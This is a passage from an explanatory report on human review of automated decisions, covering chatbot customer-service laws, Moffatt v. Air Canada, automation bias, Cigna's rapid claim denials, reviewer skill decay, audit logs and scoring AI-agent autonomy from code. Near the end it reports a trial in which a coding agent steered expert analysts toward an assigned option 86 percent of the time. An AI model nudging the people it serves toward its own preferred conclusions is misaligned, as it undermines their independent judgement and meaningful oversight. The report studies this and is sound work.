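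The Senate committee cites a company's own 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only 16 percent of that group, or about 13 percent of all respondents, would wait 11 minutes or more. If customers behave as they answered, a company could comply with California's law by offering a 15-minute queue, and most of the people who wanted a human would leave before reaching one. Many of them would go back to the chatbot or give up, and the company would count them as contained, meaning that they never reached a human agent.

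Spain set a much shorter limit. Its customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), covers companies with at least 250 workers, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million, as well as providers of any size that offer basic services such as electricity and passenger transport. Companies may use chatbots, but not as the only form of support. A customer who phones or writes online can ask for a person at any moment, and companies must meet 95 percent of such requests in under three minutes on average. If that person doesn't help, the customer can ask for a supervisor. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to the law firm Monlex (2026).

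The Spanish law also makes it harder for companies to assume that a silent customer's problem was solved. A phone call counts as answered only if the caller can explain her problem and ask for a person. A company can't close a case merely because its own deadline has passed, and it must give specific reasons if it refuses a customer's request. However, the law treats a complaint as resolved if it is incomplete and the customer doesn't supply the missing details in the time allowed, which must be at least ten working days.

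For banks and insurers, the new law only supplements an older law on financial services, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. The older law, as amended, also guarantees a human operator, but it sets no three-minute target for answering the phone. Firms must answer as quickly as their staff and technology allow.

EU law gives customers a narrower right when they buy financial services at a distance. Since June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has let customers dealing with a chatbot or similar online tool ask for a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. If a sector such as insurance has its own EU rules on explaining products, those may apply instead.

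American proposals are still pending. A Senate bill from July 2025 would entitle customers to an immediate transfer to a human agent based in the United States, according to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. Davy (2026) reports in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* that New York City has proposed rules that would require businesses to offer a simple way to reach a person.

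None of these rights sets a fixed legal limit on automation. The limit depends on how many customers ask for a person. If a fifth of them ask for one and get one, a company can automate at most 80 percent of its conversations. The company can reduce these requests by improving the chatbot, or by letting the wait for a person grow as long as the law allows.

### Who pays for a chatbot's mistakes

Companies can also be liable for what their chatbots tell customers. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

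Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada employee, who estimated the reduced fare at about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt flew at full price and applied on 17 November. The following February, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but it and Moffatt could not agree on a refund.

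Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (The tribunal made two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour.)

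A tribunal, not a court, decided Moffatt's case, as Business Law Today points out. The decision doesn't establish that a company must honour whatever its chatbot promises. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care, and the airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show careful testing might do better. The case also offers little guidance on modern AI, since the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

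Liability makes mistakes more expensive but doesn't require human review. If an employee who costs C$30 an hour takes a minute to check a reply, each check costs 50 cents. Even if the employee caught every mistake, checking every reply would save money only if more than about one reply in 1,600 would otherwise lead to a loss as large as Air Canada's. Most companies will find it cheaper to restrict what the chatbot may promise.

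### Support and underwriting compared

Insurance underwriting is regulated and customer support mostly isn't, and the two differ in other ways too. People often cite regulation to explain why humans still underwrite insurance while chatbots answer customers, but the other differences may also contribute. Motor insurance is a useful third case because it is regulated but otherwise has much in common with support.

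| | Customer support | Motor underwriting | Life underwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Very high; about 1.3 million inquiries a month at Klarna | High, with a new price at each renewal | Lower; one application can lead to decades of cover |
| Cost of an error | Usually a refund or a lost customer | Usually part of a year's premium, though a refusal can keep someone off the road | Up to the whole sum insured, or a family left without cover |
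| Ease of reversal | Usually easy | Fairly easy at renewal | Hard once an honest applicant has a policy |
| Speed of feedback | Often days; three months before Air Canada admitted its error | Months or years, from claims on many policies | Often decades |
| Legal trigger | The customer asks for a person, in Spain and soon in California | A significant automated decision, in the EU and Britain | The same, with stricter rules for health data |
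| Usual human role | Takes over on request or when the chatbot fails | Handles unusual cases | Decides referred cases, and often refusals and higher prices |

It is doubtful that regulation has left underwriting far behind customer support in automation. The straight-through rate for British life cover is higher than the share of chats that Klarna's chatbot handled in its first month. The two figures measure different things, though, so they don't show that underwriting is ahead.

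Insurance is a better test of the law's effect. Software routinely prices motor insurance despite Article 22 of the GDPR, while underwriters still decide specialty commercial risks that few review rules cover. Klarna resumed hiring people for customer support, although no law required it. In all of these cases, the difficulty of the work and the consequences of mistakes are a better guide to how much people are involved than the law is.

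The other features tend to occur together, so it is much harder to say which matters most. Legislators also regulate some decisions because mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse. For that reason, regulated work would involve more people even if the regulation had no effect.

California could provide cleaner evidence. From January, researchers could compare how often customers reach a person at companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold, if the companies shared the data. But that would measure the effect of a right to ask for a person, which is a much weaker rule than prior human review.

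### When a chat contains a regulated decision

A homeowner asks her insurer's chatbot what to do about a leak under her bath. The chatbot can tell her that her policy excludes gradual leaks as general information, but if it adds that the insurer won't pay for this one, it has refused a claim. If the refusal affects her significantly, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply, whether she receives it by chat or by letter.

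She may not notice which of the two answers she got. If she reads about the exclusion and drops the matter, the insurer may have a record of a resolved conversation but not of a claim or a refusal. If the answer was wrong, she might have a case like Moffatt's, but she would have to discover the error before she could bring it.

Spanish law closes part of this gap by counting any customer's statement that a service was defective as a complaint, whatever the company calls it internally. The amended law for insurers uses nearly the same words, so an insurer can't avoid the rules on complaints by filing such a conversation under "questions".

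Connecting a customer to a person doesn't satisfy a legal duty to have a qualified person decide. Suppose a member of a California health plan asks a chatbot whether the plan will pay for a knee scan. Under SB 1120, the chatbot may tell her that a clinician has decided the scan is medically unnecessary, but it may not make that decision itself. If the plan is large enough for AB 1609 to apply, it could comply with that law by connecting her to a support agent within 15 minutes, but the agent couldn't lawfully make the decision either. AB 1609 also doesn't require that the agent be able to change anything.

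According to a California Assembly analysis of AB 1609, endless chatbot loops can be especially harmful when customers need help with legal rights, disputed transactions, debts or healthcare. Conversations about these subjects are also among the most likely to involve a regulated decision.

Compliance therefore depends heavily on the first step of the conversation, working out what the customer wants. Software that recognises the homeowner's message as a claim can send it to whoever must decide it, and still answer questions about opening hours by itself. If the software mistakes the claim for a question, it may turn her away without any review, and the insurer's containment rate will rise.

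## Whether required human review changes decisions

Required human review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

Suppose a system gets a share e of cases wrong. Reviewers correct a share d of those errors but spoil a share f of the correct outputs. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

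Suppose an insurer's software proposes decisions on 10,000 applications and gets 4 percent of them wrong. The underwriters correct 40 percent of those 400 errors, which leaves 240. If they also wrongly change 1 percent of the 9,600 correct decisions, they add 96 errors, and the error rate after review is 3.4 percent. If they wrongly change 2 percent, they add 192 errors, and the error rate is 4.3 percent, higher than it would have been without review.

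Review lowers the error rate only if f, the share of the software's correct decisions that underwriters wrongly change, is below ed ÷ (1 − e), where e is the software's error rate and d is the share of its errors that underwriters correct. That limit is about 1.7 percent here. If better software made mistakes in only 1 percent of cases, the limit would fall to 0.4 percent. Underwriters who improved decisions last year could therefore make them worse after an upgrade, even if they reviewed cases in the same way.

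In other words, the condition is that more than half of the reviewers' changes have to be right. Both groups of underwriters make 160 corrections, out of 256 changes for those who spoil 1 percent and 352 for those who spoil 2 percent.

The formula counts every mistake equally. A wrongful refusal can hurt an applicant far more than a slightly wrong price, so a review that prevents refusals may be worth having even if it adds some pricing errors. Using the formula also requires knowing which decisions were right, which a life insurer may not find out for decades.

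### Experiments with wrong advice

Reviewers with automation bias accept too many of the system's errors, which lowers d. Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

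| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Error rate after review, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the formula to a system that is wrong 30 percent of the time, as the suggestions for those 40 mammograms were. Only the very experienced radiologists would have improved on the suggestions, and only by about one percentage point. The others would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion.

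These figures don't carry over directly to a hospital or an insurer. The AI product was fictitious, and a system that is wrong 30% of the time would be a poor one. Radiologists also often disagree about these ratings, so some of the spoiled answers may be ordinary differences of opinion.

In a randomised crossover study published by Wang and colleagues in 2023, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, both with and without AI assistance. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with assistance. This figure doesn't show whether assistance raised or lowered the total number of errors. If assistance had cut errors from 100 to 40, and automation bias had caused 18 of those 40, patients would still have been much better off.

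*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green, reviews research on how people use risk scores, such as estimates of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudge when to depart from it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a score also gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A score can therefore change a decision even if the person doesn't accept the number. An underwriter who sees a high mortality score might similarly give less weight to a doctor's letter that explains one bad blood test.

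Explanations of the system's output don't reliably help. In some of the studies Green cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI, which *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance in decision tasks but improved it in tasks that involved creating something. It also improved performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and reduced it when the AI was better.

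This standard is demanding, because a doctor with AI can do better than the doctor alone and still do worse than the AI. But it is the right standard for a law that requires prior review if the firm would otherwise let the software decide alone. By this standard, review is most likely to raise accuracy when the software is less accurate than the reviewers, which is also when firms have the least reason to automate.

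### Judges, police officers and caseworkers

In practice, people sometimes override automated systems often and sometimes hardly at all, and both can cause harm. According to Green, judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode risk scores that recommended release and detained the defendants instead. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Their overrides added to racial disparities in detention.

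It is harder to say how many of those overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released. Insurers have the same problem, since they rarely learn how long a declined applicant lived.

Police officers in London trusted their live facial recognition system too much, judging three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

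In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of possible child neglect. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the software's errors. They may have had information about the families that the score lacked, which is one of the better reasons to expect a reviewer to help.

### Recruiters and the red pile

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers talked to the British regulator, the ICO, about automated recruitment. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

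In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO's view is that she rubber-stamped the reds and that the software therefore rejected them, even though she considered other candidates properly.

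The employers used these tools to save time, and ICO's *Key findings* notes that this conflicted with meaningful review most noticeably when they rejected applicants. In one of its examples, a company gets about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending five minutes on each would take a recruiter 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and few companies that bought a tool to sort applications would spend that long reviewing them.

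These employers didn't realize they were automating decisions, so they hadn't set up the safeguards that British law requires when decisions are automated. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

The employers volunteered, so they aren't a representative sample, and firms with more to hide may well have stayed away. The ICO found that managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates, but it didn't study outcomes, so its findings don't show that those candidates deserved an interview.

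Life insurers that send refusals and higher prices to an underwriter at least assign their reviewers the cases in which a mistake would hurt the applicant most.

In surveys, most businesses that use AI report that people check its output. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), draws on interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Sixteen percent used AI. Of those, 84 percent reported at least some human input or checking of its output, 67 percent reported a significant amount, and 2 percent reported none.

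Most of this checking probably has little to do with decisions about people. Eighty-five percent of the AI users had tools for processing or generating text, so someone who proofreads an email before sending it may count as a checker. The answers also came from whoever was responsible for technology, who may not know how carefully colleagues check the output. The ICO reports a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37 percent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

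Financial firms also reported little full automation in a 2024 Bank of England survey, cited in ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). They said 55 percent of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The recruitment findings are a reason to treat these figures cautiously, because those employers also believed that people were making the decisions.

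### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but this review can take very little time. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports, based on internal documents, that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that pace.

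Cigna doctors rejected claims using a system called PxDx, which former employees said showed them no patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. One rejected claim was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in a man with persistent bone pain. A Cigna doctor signed the letter telling him the test wasn't "medically necessary".

Since a doctor approved every denial, the automation rate was nominally zero. But a reviewer who confirms every decision corrects no errors and adds none, so the error rate after review is the same as before. The pace of the approvals alone doesn't show that the denials were wrong. Someone would have to reread a sample of the files to find out.

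Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that the company's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke ERISA, the employee benefits law. Cigna had argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that two of the plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx because the company hadn't used it to deny their claims.

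A doctor who approves denials without opening the files hasn't reviewed them, whether PxDx is an algorithm or a simple list of codes.

In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the plaintiffs' claims against Cigna for benefits under their plans, along with the other main claims of three of the six plaintiffs. It let the other three proceed with allegations of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed. An insurer that promises human review in its documents may therefore have to provide it even where no statute clearly requires it.

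Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Two plaintiffs remained on 24 August, when both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The existing schedule required both sides to finish questioning witnesses by the end of September and file their arguments about a class action by February 2027. When they made the request, the court hadn't decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether a 1.2-second review was lawful.

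### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for a person who oversees a system to be effective at reducing risk. She must meet all of them:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
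- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that her mind inevitably wanders, may lack this.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and takes the interests of the people affected into account.

Someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. How much power or knowledge the person needs depends on the context.

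The former employees said Cigna's doctors couldn't see the records. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study could have read every answer, and she had the authority to advance a candidate marked red. But with thousands of applications waiting, she didn't have time to read the answers and had little reason to. Giving her more information or authority wouldn't change that.

British guidance on meaningful human involvement calls for authority, training and attention to the relevant facts, which roughly covers the first two conditions. Intentions are harder to regulate. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to both find the best candidates and guard against unfairness, when the fair choice may be to interview someone who looks weaker on paper. An underwriter whose bonus depends on the number of files she closes has a similar conflict.

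Making reviewers accountable can also discourage them from overriding the software. If an underwriter has to write a report when she overrides it but not when she agrees with it, agreeing is less work. An insurer could instead ask for a short reason in both cases.

### The case against requiring oversight

Green thinks oversight requirements can be harmful as well as ineffective. He surveyed 41 policies from several countries on government algorithms. Many of them let an agency use an algorithm for serious decisions if a person oversees it. If people can't reliably catch the algorithm's mistakes, Green argues, requiring oversight gives officials and the public a false sense of security. Agencies can then adopt tools they should have improved or rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the output, although agency leaders chose the tool and set up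 the process.

Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias but still let judges use the score in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. Green objects that discretion doesn't fix an inaccurate score, since judges often override such scores in harmful ways.

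He would keep people involved in decisions, but would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. An insurance regulator could adopt the evidence requirement by asking an insurer to show that its underwriters catch errors before the regulator counts their review as a safeguard.

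One reply is that review has purposes other than accuracy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) includes accountability and the preservation of human judgement among the ethical reasons for it. Someone refused by an insurer may reasonably want a person to consider her circumstances and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Many people would call this a matter of dignity, which the error formula can't measure.

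This defence works well only when the reviewer thinks about the case, because a one-second approval gives the applicant neither consideration nor anyone who can explain the result. *Don't blame me* (2026) also reports an experiment suggesting that nominal oversight weakens people's sense of responsibility. Participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. An insurer that wants an underwriter to answer for a refusal should therefore give her a practical way to prevent it.

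Others reply that people oversee systems badly because firms design the work badly. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each expert had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every test one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the system's typical weaknesses or focused on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, and contact with other reviewers.

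The workshops produced paper prototypes and a list of design considerations, but didn't test whether reviewers would catch more errors with a redesigned screen. Some other approaches have had more direct success. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with a known probability of including the right one. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this is more accurate than letting the person choose from every possible answer. Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the system's proposal, so that it doesn't influence them at the start.

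Green's evidence gives reason not to expect too much from design, because automation bias persisted in some studies even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. But those results mostly concern people who see a recommendation and decide whether to follow it, so they are weaker evidence against arrangements in which a person decides first or handles only the cases the system can't settle.

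Reviewers may do more good if they concentrate on doubtful cases, but the law can discourage this because, under British guidance, the cases they skip count as automated. A firm that accepts this and provides the safeguards for automated decisions may treat applicants better than one that falsely claims someone reviewed every case.

### What a low override rate means

A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is idle. Suppose underwriters at two insurers each change about 1 percent of the software's proposals:

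| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate (e) | 1% | 10% |
| Errors that underwriters correct (d) | 80% | 10% |
| Correct outputs that they spoil (f) | 0.2% | 0% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Error rate after review | 0.4% | 9% |

A regulator can't tell from override rates alone whether human reviewers are catching errors. Two insurers could have the same low override rate, one because its underwriters are excellent but rarely need to intervene, and the other because its underwriters miss nine errors out of ten.

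A high override rate isn't reassuring either. In the example with 10,000 applications, the underwriters who wrongly overrode 2 percent of the correct decisions had the higher override rate and the worse results. Green notes that some guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is really automated. A firm could respond by telling staff to override more often, but this would mostly raise f unless staff also got better at recognising errors.

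Distinguishing the two insurers requires measuring d and f. One way is to plant files with known errors among the ordinary ones, count how many the underwriters catch, and remove the planted files before they affect anyone. Planting files known to be correct would show how often underwriters spoil a good decision. The test needs a fair number of files, because an underwriter who catches 40 percent of errors would catch 20 out of 50 on average but could easily catch 14 or 26 by chance.

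Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake somebody anticipated. An insurer can also have a second underwriter decide a random sample of files without seeing the software's proposal or her colleague's answer. When she disagrees with either, a senior underwriter can examine the file. If underwriters regularly make better decisions without the proposal than with it, automation bias is a likely explanation. Audits of review logs are cheaper and can reveal that nobody opened a file, but they can't show whether someone who opened it understood it.

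### Losing the skill to check

Underwriters learn to recognize misleading medical records by deciding thousands of applications. If software takes over most of them, underwriters get less practice, and new ones may never get enough. The correction rate d can then fall over the years even if the rules, the screen and the staffing stay the same.

The most direct evidence comes from a study at several medical centres by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found an adenoma in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, caution that the study was observational. The doctors may have lost skill, but they may also have made less effort or seen different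 patients.

Aviation has dealt with the problem for longer. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, citing an increase in handling errors. A later study of 126 airline pilots found that recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flight experience. Experienced pilots who have mostly monitored the autopilot may therefore be less prepared to fly manually than their experience suggests.

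Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. An American airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The EU's AI Act requires firms to assign oversight to competent people but, as Gan and Gan point out, doesn't specify how those people stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

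Gan and Gan use a model to show why even a careful firm might let its reviewers' skills decline when they work alongside an automated checker. The better the checker is, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the firm spends less on practice. In their numerical illustration, a firm with a highly informative checker catches 99.3 percent of errors, compared with 86.8 percent at a firm with a less informative one. When the checkers fail, the first firm's staff catch only 21.5 percent, while the second firm's catch 75 percent. The gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods as the first firm retrains its staff.

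These numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the effect in any real company. But they show that testing reviewers with all their tools on can miss the problem, so an insurer that relies on underwriters as its fallback should also test them without the software.

A firm also cannot wait until something breaks to retrain its staff. If training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose a tenth of their skill each period, Gan and Gan calculate that the firm has to start with 37 percent more skill than it needs. In the meantime, reviewers can catch more errors by flagging more outputs. In the illustration, raising the share of correct outputs that staff flag from 5 to 20 percent lifts the share of errors they catch from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. If every flag reversed a decision, this would do far more harm than good at an insurer with a 4 percent error rate, because underwriters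 would wrongly reverse nearly a fifth of all cases. Flagging more outputs makes sense only if a flag leads to a second look.

Life insurers already send some fast-route applicants, chosen at random, through full underwriting to check the program. These random holdouts can also keep underwriters in practice and test their judgement if the underwriters decide each case before seeing the software's risk class.

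## Measuring autonomy and following it over time

An insurer that reports an automation rate of 63 percent has counted the cases that its own software marked as automatic. The rate doesn't show whether underwriters considered the other 37 percent, and it can fall the next year even if the software improves. Checking whether underwriters considered those cases, or whether the software improved, requires records of individual cases.

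### What to record for each case

Suppose the software proposed a more expensive risk class for the teacher's application at 10:02. An underwriter opened the file at 14:15, looked at the prescription record and a doctor's letter, and chose the standard class at 14:21. The policy took effect at 14:30, and the teacher never appealed. An insurer that stores these details for every application can calculate the following measures.

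| Entry in the log | Measures that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Proposed outcome | Override rate, by comparison with the final outcome |
| Final outcome, and when it took effect | Automation rate for each class of decision |
| Reviewer | Workload, and differences between reviewers |
| Time spent | Labour saving; share of reviews that lasted only seconds |
| Evidence opened | Share of reviews in which someone looked at the underlying records |
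| Appeal and its result | Appeal rate; share of appeals that change the decision |
| Reasons the case went to a person | Shares that the law, the system and the firm's own policy hold back |

The software has to store its proposal before the underwriter sees it. If her decision overwrites the proposal, nobody can work out later how often underwriters changed what the software proposed. The time at which the decision took effect shows whether it waited for her approval or she could only override it afterwards.

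An application may go to a human reviewer for more than one reason, so the log should store them all. If it stores only one, a case that the law requires a person to review and that the software would have referred anyway will be counted only under whichever reason the programmer put first.

The log also has to start early enough. If software steers a customer away from a product before she applies, a log that begins with submitted applications won't show it.

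Times and clicks are imperfect evidence of review. A file can stay open over lunch, and an underwriter who knows that her manager counts opened documents can open them all without reading any. The data will be more reliable if her bonus doesn't depend on them. The insurer also has to protect the log, which contains applicants' health information and a minute-by-minute record of employees at work.

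### When a review leaves no trace

The nominal automation rate treats a case as human if a person's name is on the decision. Effective automation adds the cases that a person passed without considering:

effective automation = automation rate + (1 − automation rate) × share of reviewed cases with no real review

The hypothetical life insurer described earlier sends all adverse cases to underwriters and automates 63 percent of its 10,000 applications. Auditors draw a random sample of 400 from the other 3,700. They decide in advance that a case shows no sign of review if the underwriter decided it within ten seconds without opening a record. They find 60 such cases, or 15 percent of the sample, with a margin of error of 3.5 points at 95 percent confidence. Effective automation is therefore 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.15, or about 69 percent, and probably between 67 and 70. Halving the margin of error would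 take a sample four times as large.

The average of 15 percent makes the problem look smaller than it is. The software couldn't settle 2,100 of the 3,700 cases, so underwriters had to do real work on those. The unreviewed cases must nearly all come from the other 1,600, where the software had already produced a proposal for them to sign. Fifteen percent of 3,700 is 555, which is more than a third of 1,600, and every one of those proposals was for a refusal or worse terms. An audit that samples each type of case separately would detect this.

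In Britain, the insurer would owe those 555 people the safeguards for automated decisions. It probably hasn't offered them, because it believes an underwriter decided. The insurer may also have had no legal ground for automating the decisions, because life underwriting uses health data.

The audit can mistake a real review for a cursory one, or a cursory review for a real one. An experienced underwriter might correctly recognise a hopeless application from its summary in eight seconds, while another might open every document without reading any of them.

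People can also work hard on a case and still reach the conclusion the software favoured. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. If each choice had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have chosen its favoured option about half the time.

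The analysts didn't necessarily choose badly, because such questions often have more than one reasonable answer. But a log of their work would show that experts opened the evidence and made decisions. The invented insurer's remaining 31 percent of cases show some sign of human review, but that doesn't establish that the underwriters reached their own conclusions.

### When every product improves and the total falls

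Suppose another insurer sells motor and life policies and handles 10,000 applications a year.

| | Motor applications | Motor automated | Life applications | Life automated | Total automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8,000 | 90% | 2,000 | 30% | 78% |
| Second year | 5,000 | 94% | 5,000 | 40% | 67% |

The automation rate rose for both products, but the overall rate fell by 11 points because life insurance, which is harder to automate, grew from a fifth of the applications to half. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An executive who saw only the last column might conclude that the software had gotten worse or that a regulator had tightened the rules.

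The usual remedy is to hold the mix constant. With the first year's mix, the second year's rates would give a total of 83 percent (0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 40), so better automation added about 5 points and the change in mix took away about 16. With the second year's mix, the gain is 7 points and the loss is 18. Either mix is defensible as long as the insurer uses the same one each time.

An insurer could also raise its total by changing its mix of business, without changing its software. For example, it could sell more travel insurance or stop offering life cover to people over 60. Changes within a product have the same effect, so a life insurer should also hold the mix of ages and sums insured constant.

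Definitions also change. If the insurer decides in March that cases approved in batches count as automated, its rate will jump that month. It can recalculate the earlier months on the new definition, but only if it kept the individual records.

### Scoring a system from its code

Someone without access to the case log may still be able to read the software. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose scoring an agent from its orchestration code, the program that passes a language model's outputs to tools, other agents and people. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and rated five attributes:

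| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Particular tools for particular actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Can't directly alter the machine it runs on | Access to the internet and the machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible but finite | No set end |
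| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Three researchers scored ten applications. They agreed that eight could run arbitrary code and that seven should get the highest autonomy score for human involvement. All ten at least kept logs.

The raters' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, but it varied a lot by attribute. They agreed fairly well about orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65) but poorly about what actions an application could take (0.30), partly because developers add their own tools and other frameworks. Observability was also hard to rate (0.47), since a log that helps a developer fix bugs may be useless to the person who is supposed to supervise the application.

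Human involvement is hard to score from AutoGen's setting for it alone, which has three values: always, terminate and never. An agent set to "always" can carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply, so the user can stop an action but no longer has to approve it. An application can also consult the user through one agent while several others work without asking anyone. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest it might depend on which actions need approval.

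Reading code takes little effort and doesn't require running a potentially harmful agent. The method suits insurance well. If an insurer's program can't send a refusal without an underwriter's identification, then prior review is built into it, and an auditor can confirm this in an afternoon. If somebody later removed the requirement, the program's version history would show the date.

Code shows which arrangement the firm has built, but not how many applications take each path or whether the underwriter reads anything before she enters her identification. Counting the cases still requires the log.

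### Usage data from AI agents

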